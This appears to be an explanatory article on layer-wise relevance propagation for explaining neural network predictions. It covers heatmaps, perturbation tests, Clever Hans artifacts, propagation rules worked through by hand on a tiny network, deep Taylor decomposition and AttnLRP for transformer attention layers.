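# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation: Explaining the Predictions of Deep Networks and Finding Faults in Their Training Data

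## Explaining a single prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a trained neural network. It takes the score the network gave a class, such as "rooster", for one photograph and divides it among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, and colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap. LRP also works on sound and text, where it divides the score among audio samples or words.

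Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in the journal PLOS ONE in 2015, in a paper called *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted a human expert to be able to check the basis for a classification by a network that someone else had already trained, without changing the network or training a second model to explain it.

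### What a network computes

A deep network consists of neurons arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies each value it receives by a separate weight, adds up the products and usually a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer has one neuron for each class, whose value is the output score of that class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct labels of many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels.

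Each of these steps is easy to understand, but there are a great many of them. One network that Bach and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has three layers of 1,296 neurons each between input and output. There are more than three million weights between those layers alone, and the network is tiny by current standards. It classified 99.2% of the digits correctly, but nobody could tell from that figure or from the weights which strokes it relied on.

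Engineers usually measure a classifier by its accuracy on test data, examples kept out of training. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but little else if the test examples come from the same collection, because they then have the same quirks. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, retell a medical case in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that asthma patients with heart problems ran a much lower risk than healthy people. This was true in the records, since most of those patients had been under strict medical supervision. More records of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that relaxed its supervision because of the predictions would have had more deaths. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*,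 therefore treat inspecting what a model has learned as part of testing it.

### Two questions about one prediction

Someone who asks why a network classified a picture as a rooster may want to know which changes to the picture would alter the score. Sensitivity analysis answers this question with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when each pixel's value changes very slightly. The person may instead want to know how much each part of the picture contributes to the current score. Decomposition methods such as LRP answer this question by dividing the score among the inputs.

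The answers can lie in different parts of the same picture. Samek, Wiegand and Müller take a photograph in which yellow flowers hide part of a rooster. Replacing the flowers with the missing parts of the bird would probably raise the rooster score, so the flowers matter to anyone who asks about changes. They are no evidence of a rooster, though. The present score rests on the bird's red comb and wattle, and that is where the heatmap for this photograph has its relevance. (The half of the example about the flowers is an argument and not a measurement. It also stretches the gradient somewhat: painting in half a bird is a large change, and the gradient covers only tiny ones.)

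*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the contrast between sensitivity analysis and decomposition with a classifier that has no hidden layers, where it is easier to see. The classifier's score is the sum of each input times its weight. Suppose the first input has weight 3 and value 0, and the second has weight 1 and value 2, so the score is 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. A common form of sensitivity analysis squares the weights and gives the inputs 9 and 1. Decomposition gives them 0 and 2, which add up to the score. It gives an input a share only if the input is present and the classifier reacts to it. The sensitivities add up to 10, which, as Montavon and colleagues point out, is the squared length of the gradient. That sum measures how steeply the score varies around these input values, but does not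 explain the score itself.

Both questions are reasonable. Someone refused a loan may care most about what would change the outcome, but decomposition is better for finding out what a correct answer is based on.

In a deep network, nobody can read the products off like this, because every input passes through many layers before it reaches the score. LRP works backward one layer at a time. It splits the output score among the neurons of the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. The formula for the split is called the propagation rule. The total must stay the same in every layer, a requirement known as conservation. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation alone leaves the split largely undetermined. They construct a split that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the score, so that nothing in a picture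 can count against the prediction. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and a user has to choose among them.

### Reading a heatmap

Heatmaps usually show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue, with zero in the middle of the scale. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, follows this convention and rescales the values to fit between −1 and 1. When each heatmap is scaled separately in this way, the same shade of red can represent different amounts of relevance in different heatmaps.

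Relevance always refers to one class. Red pixels raised the score of that class and blue pixels lowered it, and the user may pick any class, including one that the network did not predict. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 4, which is open at the top. The gap is strongly positive in the heatmap for "4", but negative in the heatmap for "9" computed from the same image, because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop. Blank paper can have relevance here only because the researchers coded white as −1 and black as 1. If white had been 0, the gap would have received no relevance, like the first input in the sum above.

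Negative relevance can also appear when a prediction is correct. Samek, Wiegand and Müller show a message from an internet discussion group that a network correctly assigned to medicine. The words "sickness", "body" and "discomfort" are red, while "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" are blue because they count against medicine and would suit a group about space. Sensitivity analysis picks out much the same medical words, but it cannot separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it, because squaring removes the sign.

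Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, warn against judging a heatmap by how neatly it covers the object. If the network uses the background, a good heatmap has relevance there. One photograph in the 2015 paper on LRP shows a tabby cat on a road, and part of the relevance for "tabby cat" lies on the road surface. Bach and colleagues attribute this to the asphalt's resemblance to fur in colour and texture. They may well be right, but this is their interpretation, since the heatmap shows only where the relevance lies and how much there is, not which feature of the road surface matters.

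The amount of blue, or negative relevance, in a heatmap depends partly on the propagation rule. On the same photographs, one setting gave fine-grained heatmaps with much negative relevance, and another gave almost entirely positive ones. A heatmap without blue is therefore weak evidence that nothing in the picture counted against the class.

### The perturbation test

A heatmap can look sensible to a person and still misrepresent the network. The usual check is the perturbation test, which many papers call pixel flipping. The tester alters the pixels in order of relevance, most relevant first, and records the output score after each step. If the score depends on the pixels marked most relevant, it should fall fast.

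Bach and colleagues ran the first version of this test on handwritten digits, where altering a pixel meant switching it between black and white. The score of the true class dropped sharply when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and only slowly when they began with pixels whose relevance was close to zero. To test negative relevance, they took images of a 3, computed the heatmap for the wrong class "8", and flipped the most negative pixels. After a certain number of flips, the network classified the 3 as an 8. The same procedure turned a 4 into a noisy blob on a stick and raised the score for "9" only moderately. They add that digits are probably a favorable case for the method, since networks learn them well and people and networks may use similar features.

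A pixel in a colour photograph has no obvious opposite, so Samek and colleagues replaced square patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, 100 patches per image, or 15.7% of the picture. They did this on 5,040 images from each of three collections and averaged the drop in score over all steps. LRP produced the largest drop on all three, followed by deconvolution, an older method that runs a network's filters backwards. Sensitivity analysis did worst, and on one collection it did worse than replacing patches in random order.

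All five researchers also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP. They argue, reasonably, that the test does not favour their method, because it makes no use of conservation. But the test replaces whole patches, while a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. The result is therefore good evidence that LRP finds pixels a prediction depends on, but weaker evidence that sensitivity analysis fails to find the pixels where a tiny change would affect the prediction most.

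A more general weakness is that a photograph full of noise patches resembles nothing in the training data. Its score may fall because the network has lost the evidence it was using, or because the picture is strange. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised this objection and proposed removing the pixels from the training images too, training a new network on them, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. This takes a lot of computation, with five training runs for every method and every amount of removal. The new network is also different from the one whose heatmap was being tested, so the procedure measures whether the removed pixels held useful information more than whether the original network used them.

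The problem is substantial. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) altered pixels at random and found that predictions changed even though most of the picture remained plainly visible. In their comparison, common versions of the test often failed to tell real heatmaps from random ones, and deleting pixels failed in this way on all four networks they tried. The type of network also matters. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), masking random parts of images changed the predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, much sooner than those of a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches. A steep fall may therefore be due partly to the network rather than the heatmap.

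Gentler replacements for the removed pixels help. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm, which continues the surrounding image into the hole. Cohen and colleagues use an image generator to repaint the most relevant regions as the class with the second-highest score, and check whether the prediction switches to that class. Their ranking of methods agreed better with human preferences than the older tests did, but people may prefer heatmaps for reasons unrelated to the network. The approach also works only for classes that the generator can paint. The plain test remains in use. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which compares heatmaps for a recent type of image network, replaces pixels with the mean colour, then repeats the evaluation with blurring because results depend on the replacement. A single falling curve is weak evidence, so an evaluation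 should at least try a second replacement and include a random ordering as a baseline.

### Clever Hans predictors

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to its questioners, who unknowingly shifted their posture slightly when the taps reached the right number.

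Networks can succeed in the same way. An artifact is a feature of the data, such as a watermark, that occurs with a class only because of how the data were collected or processed. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that gives right answers on its test data by relying on an artifact. Its accuracy stays high as long as the test data contain the artifact, so the fault appears only when someone uses the model on data without it.

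The perturbation test doesn't reveal whether a model relies on the wrong features either. If a network relies on a watermark, a heatmap with all its relevance on the watermark will easily pass the test, because it correctly shows what the network uses. Someone who knows the subject has to look at the heatmap and recognise that the marked region should not affect the decision. The group in Berlin has built further work on this step. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* describes partly automated searches through large numbers of heatmaps for what it calls Clever-Hans behaviours, so that the model can be made to unlearn them.

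Once people find such a fault, they can correct it in three places. During preprocessing, they can crop, rescale or otherwise clean the data before the network receives them. They can change the feature representation, the quantities that the model computes from an input and bases its decision on, so that the artifact no longer affects the score. Or they can add, drop or replace training examples until the artifact is no longer correlated with the class.

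## A small network worked by hand

Anyone who crops photographs or drops training examples because of a heatmap relies on the propagation rule that produced it. The rules are short enough to work through by hand on a very small network, and even there they give different results.

The network has two inputs with the values 1 and 2, two hidden neurons called a and b, and one output. Neuron a has weights 1 and 1, so its sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Neuron b has weights 2 and −0.5, so its sum is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1. Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero, so their activations are 3 and 1. The output has weight 1 for a and −1 for b, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. No neuron has a bias, the constant that most neurons in real networks add to their sum.

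### The basic rule

A neuron's contribution to a neuron in the next layer is its activation times the weight between them. Let z_ij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and let R_i and R_j be their relevances. The basic rule, which some papers call LRP-0 or the z-rule, is:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

The fraction is neuron i's share of neuron j's total input. Neuron j passes its relevance down in these proportions, and neuron i's relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the neurons above it.

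The fractions for each neuron j add up to 1, so j passes down exactly the relevance it has, and the rule satisfies conservation. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out.

The output starts with a relevance equal to its score, 2. Neuron a contributed 3 to that score and neuron b contributed −1, so a receives a relevance of 3/2 × 2 = 3 and b receives −1/2 × 2 = −1. The relevance of b is negative because b lowered the score.

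Neuron a got 1 of its 3 from the first input and 2 from the second, so it passes them relevances of 1 and 2. Neuron b got 2 from the first input and −1 from the second, so it passes 2/1 × (−1) = −2 to the first and −1/1 × (−1) = 1 to the second. The first input ends with 1 − 2 = −1 and the second with 2 + 1 = 3, which add up to the score of 2. The second input gains relevance through b because it lowered b's activation, and b lowered the class score.

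### Epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta

The basic rule works poorly when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 100 from one input and −99 from another, its sum is 1, and the rule assigns the first input 100 times the neuron's relevance and the second −99 times. Bach and colleagues point out that the relevance assigned to inputs can grow without limit as the sum approaches zero.

The first remedy is the epsilon rule, which adds a small number ε to the denominator if the sum is positive and subtracts it if the sum is negative. With ε = 1, the output's denominator grows from 2 to 3, so a receives 3/3 × 2 = 2 and b receives −1/3 × 2 ≈ −0.67. Neuron a now divides by 4 and passes 0.5 to the first input and 1 to the second. Neuron b divides by 2 and passes them about −0.67 and 0.33. The inputs end with about −0.17 and 1.33, a total of 1.17. ε absorbs the remaining 0.83, so this rule doesn't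 conserve relevance exactly, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

The effect of ε depends on the size of the sums in the network. An ε of 1 has a drastic effect here but would hardly matter in a layer whose sums are in the hundreds.

The gamma rule, a later addition, gives more weight to positive contributions. It replaces every weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise, and then applies the basic rule. With γ = 1, positive weights double and negative ones stay the same. The contributions at the output become 6 and −1, which sum to 5, so a receives 6/5 × 2 = 2.4 and b receives −1/5 × 2 = −0.4. Neuron a still splits its relevance one to two, into 0.8 and 1.6. Neuron b now has contributions of 4 and −1, which sum to 3, so it passes on 4/3 × (−0.4) ≈ −0.53 and −1/3 × (−0.4) ≈ 0.13. The inputs therefore receive total relevances of about 0.27 and 1.73.

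Bach and colleagues also proposed the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive contributions (z⁺) and negative ones (z⁻) separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α z⁺_ij / Σ_i z⁺_ij − β z⁻_ij / Σ_i z⁻_ij) R_j, with α − β = 1

With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. The output passes its whole relevance of 2 to neuron a and nothing to b. Neuron a splits this in a 1:2 ratio between the inputs, which receive about 0.67 and 1.33.

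| Rule | Neuron a | Neuron b | First input | Second input | Sum of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

Another common setting, α = 2 and β = 1, allows negative relevance again. It conserves relevance only at neurons that receive both positive and negative contributions. Neuron a receives no negative contributions, so its β term would be zero and it would pass on twice its relevance. The inputs would end with −1.33 and 7.33, which add up to three times the score. This rarely happens in real networks, where neurons have many inputs.

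The sign of β varies between papers. The formula above follows the 2017 tutorial. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two parts and require α + β = 1, so α = 2, β = 1 in the formula above becomes α = 2, β = −1 in their notation. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, drop α and write the coefficients as 1 + β and −β. Unless β is 0, a reader who copies its value from one paper into software that uses another paper's convention can get a different rule without noticing.

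### Why the first input changes sign

The first input affects the score through two paths. It adds 1 through a, but it also adds 2 to b, which the output subtracts. The basic rule counts both paths in full, so the input's relevance is −1. The epsilon rule shrinks both paths, but it shrinks the one through b more because b's sum is smaller. The gamma rule sends less of the negative relevance through b, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes that path entirely. The input's relevance rises from −1 to 0.67 as the path through b loses weight.

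The network's behaviour doesn't show which sign is right for the first input. A small increase in that input lowers the score, which suggests a negative sign. Setting it to zero, however, leaves the score at exactly 2, because a drops to 2 and b, whose sum is now −1, switches off. By that test the first input has no effect. The only result common to all the rules is that the second input matters more, and setting that input to zero does lower the score, from 2 to −1.

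### Gradient times input

The basic rule can be described more simply as multiplying each input's value by its gradient. Multiplying the weights along each path from an input through active neurons, then adding the products, gives that input's gradient. For the first input this is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, and for the second it is 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.5. Multiplying these gradients by the input values gives −1 and 3, the same results as the basic rule.

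In every ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives each input a relevance equal to its value times its gradient. Suppose that each neuron in some layer has relevance equal to its activation times its gradient, R_j = a_j g_j. This is true at the output, where the activation is the score and the gradient is 1. Without a bias, an active neuron's activation equals the weighted sum of its inputs, so a_j cancels the denominator in the basic rule and leaves R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij g_j. By the chain rule, the sum on the right is the gradient of neuron i, so the relationship also holds one layer down, and so on to the inputs. Inactive neurons drop out of both calculations because their activation is zero and they pass no gradient back.

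*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) set out this equivalence a year after LRP appeared. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the basic rule as gradient times input, because this involves no division and so needs no ε. The equivalence also implies conservation, because the products of gradient and input add up to the score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this from the fact that doubling all the inputs of such a network doubles its score.

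With other activation functions, the two methods give different results. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that LRP replaces the function's slope at each neuron with the ratio of the neuron's output to its input. For the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, the slope at an input of 2 is about 0.07, but the ratio is about 0.48. A neuron whose output is near its maximum therefore still passes on relevance under LRP, even when its gradient is almost zero.

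The equivalence is a problem for deep ReLU networks because their gradients are noisy, which researchers call the shattered gradient problem. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each small region of inputs and jumps at the border to the next. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so a tiny change to a picture may cross many borders and change the gradient a great deal while barely changing the score.

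The 2017 tutorial uses a small ReLU network that outputs the larger of two numbers to show how an explanation can jump when the inputs barely change. For inputs of 1.01 and 1, gradient times input assigns 1.01 to the first input and nothing to the second. For inputs of 1 and 1.01, it assigns everything to the second, though the output is still 1.01. The alpha-beta rule with β = 0 assigns about 0.51 and 0.50 for the first pair, and 0.50 and 0.51 for the second.

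Samek, Arras and colleagues add a second cause in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Gradient times input implicitly compares the picture with one in which every value is zero. This all-zero picture is usually very far from the actual one, and they argue that the distance produces spurious negative relevance.

The epsilon rule reduces the noise somewhat. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) rewrites it as gradient times input, except that an active ReLU multiplies the gradient by the neuron's sum divided by the sum plus ε instead of passing it on in full. In the example, the factors are 3/4 for a, 1/2 for b and 2/3 for the output. The factor is smallest for barely active neurons, which a small change in the input could switch off. With a small ε, though, the result stays close to gradient times input. *Explainable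 AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found a resemblance even at ε = 0.1, a fairly large value for its small network.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues designed their rules to conserve relevance and give plausible heatmaps, but did not derive them from a deeper principle. Montavon, Bach and colleagues tried to supply such a principle in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015).

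The Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a straight line (or its equivalent in many dimensions). If the score at the reference point is zero, the score of the actual picture is roughly a sum with one term per pixel. Each term is the gradient at the reference point times the difference between the pixel's actual value and its reference value, and can serve as that pixel's relevance. A good reference point would be almost the same picture without the object, such as a street scene with the building blurred out. Finding one for a deep network is slow and may fail, and the nearest picture with a score of zero may look just like the original.

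Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding one neuron at a time. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it, finds a reference point where that relevance is zero, and uses the terms of the expansion as the shares of relevance to pass down. Such a point is easy to find for a single ReLU neuron, and the choice of point determines the propagation rule.

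Neuron b, for example, has inputs 1 and 2, and its sum is zero wherever twice the first input equals half the second. Lowering only the inputs with positive weights reduces the first input to 0.5 and leaves the second at 2, so the reference point is (0.5, 2). Only the first input has changed, so it receives all of b's relevance, as under the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. Lowering both inputs in proportion ends at (0, 0) and gives the basic rule. The gamma rule with γ = 1 lowers the first input twice as fast as the second, relative to their values, and ends at about (0.33, 1.33). As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches the alpha-beta rule with β = 0.

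Another option is the nearest point at which the neuron's sum is zero, which for neuron a is (−0.5, 0.5). Choosing it gives the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. This works for inputs that can take any value, but ReLU activations can't be negative, so Montavon and colleagues prefer the alpha-beta rule with β = 0 in hidden layers, which they call the z⁺-rule.

Applying the method below the top layers requires assuming that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive number c that stays roughly constant when the activation changes. The 2017 tutorial argues that c depends only weakly on any single activation, because sums over many neurons dilute the effect. A tiny network has little of this dilution. Under the alpha-beta rule with β = 0, neuron a has relevance 2 and activation 3, so c is 2/3. If a's activation rose to 6 while b's stayed at 1,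 the score and a's relevance would both be 5, and c would be 5/6.

Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if its relevances add up to the score and none are negative. They tested this on a network with one hidden layer that had to output 100 if an image of two handwritten digits contained a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With an ordinary Taylor expansion of the whole network, the sum of the relevances differed from the output by 24.5 on average. With deep Taylor decomposition, it matched the output. This confirms the algebra, but consistency is a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues note that a heatmap is also consistent if it spreads the score evenly over all pixels or assigns it all to the first pixel.

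Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object to the theory itself. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the reference point lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region, and they find nothing in the method that keeps the reference points inside it. They built a three-layer network with random weights and computed the reference points for 1,000 random inputs. Under every rule they tried, the network's gradient at some reference points differed from its gradient at the input, so those points lay in another region. An untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in trained networks. They expect the problem to be worse in larger networks, which have more regions.

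Sixt and Landgraf's second objection concerns how reference points vary. If the points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and reference point, and the noise it was meant to remove would return. If the points can move with the input, the theory hardly restricts how they move, and a suitable choice can produce any heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which divide a payoff among players and follow uniquely from four axioms, whereas nothing comparable determines a single deep Taylor heatmap.

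An all-zero input can't always serve as a reference point, although the 2015 paper requires biases to be zero or negative so that it can. A neuron with a bias of −1 is switched off at zero and has zero gradient there, so an expansion around that point attributes none of the neuron's output to its inputs.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that deep Taylor decomposition guarantees a correct explanation, but they don't show that the rules produce bad heatmaps. The smooth behaviour in the example with the larger of two numbers is real, whatever its justification. But users have to judge the rules by experiments, not by the theory.

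### Biases, pixels, pooling and normalisation

Real networks have biases, which are added to the sum but aren't inputs. Suppose neuron a had a bias of 1. Its activation would be 4 and the score 3. If the denominator includes the bias, the basic rule assigns a relevance of 4 to neuron a, of which the inputs receive 1 and 2 and the bias keeps 1. The final relevances are still −1 and 3, but their sum is 1 less than the score. With a bias of −1, the inputs' relevances would add up to more than the score.

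Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's share over the neuron's inputs. The sample code in the 2017 tutorial sets the bias to zero during the backward pass, so the inputs receive all the relevance. In the example, they would end with about −0.67 and 3.67, which add up to 3. This restores conservation by crediting the inputs with a constant that does not depend on them. For people who train their own networks, the tutorial also recommends keeping biases at zero or below.

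Pixels need a rule of their own because the basic rule gives no relevance to whichever shade happens to be coded as zero, as with the blank paper around the handwritten 4. Montavon and colleagues derived the zᴮ-rule, which uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, l and h:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij) / (Σ_i (x_i w_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij)) × R_j

Here x_i is the pixel's value, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. The rule compares each pixel's value with the one that would contribute least to the neuron's input, which is the lowest possible value if the weight is positive and the highest if it is negative. Suppose the two inputs of neuron b were pixels ranging from 0 to 4. The first would count for 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 and the second for −0.5 × (2 − 4) = 1. The second pixel would receive a third of b's relevance because its value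 of 2 suppresses b less than a value of 4 would.

Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small group of neurons with one value. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so the ordinary rules apply. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, and Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the neuron that produced it. Montavon and colleagues divide the relevance in proportion to the activations, so two neurons with activations 3 and 1 receive three quarters and one quarter. This avoids a sudden jump in relevance when another neuron's activation becomes the largest.

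Some networks also contain local renormalisation layers, which divide each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of its neighbours. Bach and colleagues skip these layers when propagating relevance backwards. Binder and colleagues use a Taylor expansion instead, which can give the neighbours relevance of the opposite sign because they suppress the neuron's activation. They compared the two treatments with a perturbation test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, measuring the area under the falling score curve, where lower is better. The expansion reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the epsilon rule and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the alpha-beta rule. On two collections of larger photographs, it clearly helped with the epsilon rule at ε = 0.01 and ε = 1, but made the results somewhat worse at ε = 100. It made little difference with the alpha-beta rule.

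### Different rules at different depths

The same experiments compared the propagation rules. With the Taylor treatment, the rules ranked in the same order on both collections of larger photographs: ε = 1, ε = 0.01, ε = 100, alpha-beta with β = 1, and last alpha-beta with β = 0. The 2017 tutorial, however, recommends the deep Taylor rules as the default, including β = 0 in the hidden layers, and reports that they beat gradient times input in a perturbation test on handwritten digits. The networks, the images and the way of removing pixels all differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that a ranking from one network may not carry over to another. If the default heatmaps are unsatisfactory, the tutorial suggests trying more rules and choosing among them by perturbation test.

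Binder and colleagues used the same rule in every layer with weights. Practitioners now often combine several rules, and the small network illustrates why. If we add a second output for another class, with weight 1 for a and 0 for b, its score is 3. The alpha-beta rule with β = 0 gives the inputs 1 and 2 for this class, and 0.67 and 1.33 for the original one. The proportions are the same, so the heatmaps look identical when each is scaled to its own maximum, even though the classes weight b differently. The basic rule gives different proportions, with 1 and 2 for the new class and −1 and 3 for the original.

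Combining the rules can keep this distinction and still avoid some of the noise. Suppose we use the basic rule from the output to the hidden neurons, and the alpha-beta rule with β = 0 from the hidden neurons to the inputs. For the original class, a receives 3 and b receives −1. Neuron a passes 1 to the first input and 2 to the second, and b passes all of its −1 to the first. The inputs end with 0 and 2, whereas for the new class they still end with 1 and 2.

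Larger networks follow the same pattern. The layers near the output are often fully connected, so each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. These layers combine evidence for and against each class, and the basic or epsilon rule preserves both kinds of evidence. The layers below are usually convolutional, applying the same small filters across the whole image. Noise builds up across these many layers, so a rule that favours positive contributions gives steadier results there. The tissue study, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in its fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

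Sixt and Landgraf accept that such combinations make heatmaps respond to the chosen class, but they criticise how people choose them. They quote a 2019 overview in which Montavon and others advise users to ask which kind of explanation a person finds most understandable. The criticism is fair, since a person may well prefer the heatmap that agrees with their expectations, and a heatmap meant to expose a fault has to be able to contradict them. It is sensible to fix the rules before looking at the cases of interest, and to report the rule and its settings for every layer.

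### Computing a heatmap

LRP needs one forward pass, which computes the network's score and stores all the activations, and one backward pass, which computes the relevance. At each layer of the backward pass, the software computes the denominators, divides the relevance by them, sends the results back through the weights and multiplies by the activations. The division and the final multiplication are simple, and every neural network library already provides the other two operations for training.

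For VGG-16, an image network with 138 million weights, a forward pass takes about 15.5 billion multiplications and additions per image, according to Samek and colleagues. They say LRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Covering up one 8 by 8 patch at a time in a 224 by 224 pixel image would take 784 forward passes. LRP's speed makes it practical to compute heatmaps for thousands of images. However, LRP requires access to the network's weights and activations, and someone has to work out a suitable rule for each new kind of layer, such as the attention layers in language models.

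## Language models and relevance through attention layers

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers like those in the small network above. The basic rule doesn't work in attention layers because they multiply activations by one another and rescale them by amounts that depend on the whole input.

### What an attention layer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer updates each token's vector using information from other tokens. It computes three new vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for the other token. The softmax function then takes the exponential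 of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers.

Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are the single numbers 2 and 4, the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5.

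Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in each vector within a steady range. It subtracts the vector's mean from every number, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies learned weights. The vectors (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1) before the weights are applied.

The basic rule works only with weights that are fixed after training, but in the product 0.75 × 2 the network computes both factors from the text, so the rule doesn't determine how much relevance each should get. Softmax makes this harder because raising one score lowers all the other weights. Gradient times input fails at normalisation because multiplying the whole vector by ten leaves the output unchanged. The products of gradient and input therefore add up to almost zero, and almost no relevance in total would reach the layers below.

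### The AttnLRP rules

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) used Taylor expansions to derive a rule for each of these operations. They keep the epsilon rule for ordinary weighted sums and pass relevance unchanged through activation functions, which have only one input and one output. Earlier implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

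**Products of activations.** Each output of the attention layer is a sum of products, so the rule first divides the output's relevance among the products and then gives half of each share to each factor. If A_ji is the weight that token j puts on token i, V_ip is the p-th number in token i's value vector, and O_jp is the resulting output, the attention weight receives:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp + ε)) R(O_jp)

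The value receives the corresponding sum over j. In the example, an output relevance of 2.5 splits into 1.5 and 1. The first attention weight and the first value get 0.75 each, and the second pair get 0.5 each. Shapley values with a zero baseline also give equal halves, because the product is zero when either factor is zero. Apart from the small ε, this rule conserves relevance. It also applies where the layer multiplies queries by keys.

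**Softmax.** If x_i are the scores, s_i the weights that softmax produces, and R(s_i) the relevances of those weights, then:

R(x_i) = x_i (R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j))

The two attention weights in the example have relevances of 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25. The first score receives 1.1 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.25) ≈ −0.21, and the second receives nothing because that score is zero. The first score's relevance is negative because raising that score would shift attention towards the smaller value and lower the output.

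AttnLRP gives up strict conservation at the softmax. A relevance of 1.25 entered the softmax and −0.21 came out. The difference of 1.46 belongs to a constant term in the Taylor expansion, and AttnLRP doesn't pass that term's relevance on. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax returns 1/N for each of its N inputs when they are all zero, so part of its output can't come from the scores. They also found that several earlier variants, which force the relevances to add up, became numerically unstable.

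A drawback of the rule is that shifting both scores equally changes their relevances, even though the attention weights stay the same. For example, adding 10 to both scores changes their relevances from −0.21 and 0 to about −2.1 and 1.9, although the sum of the relevances doesn't change.

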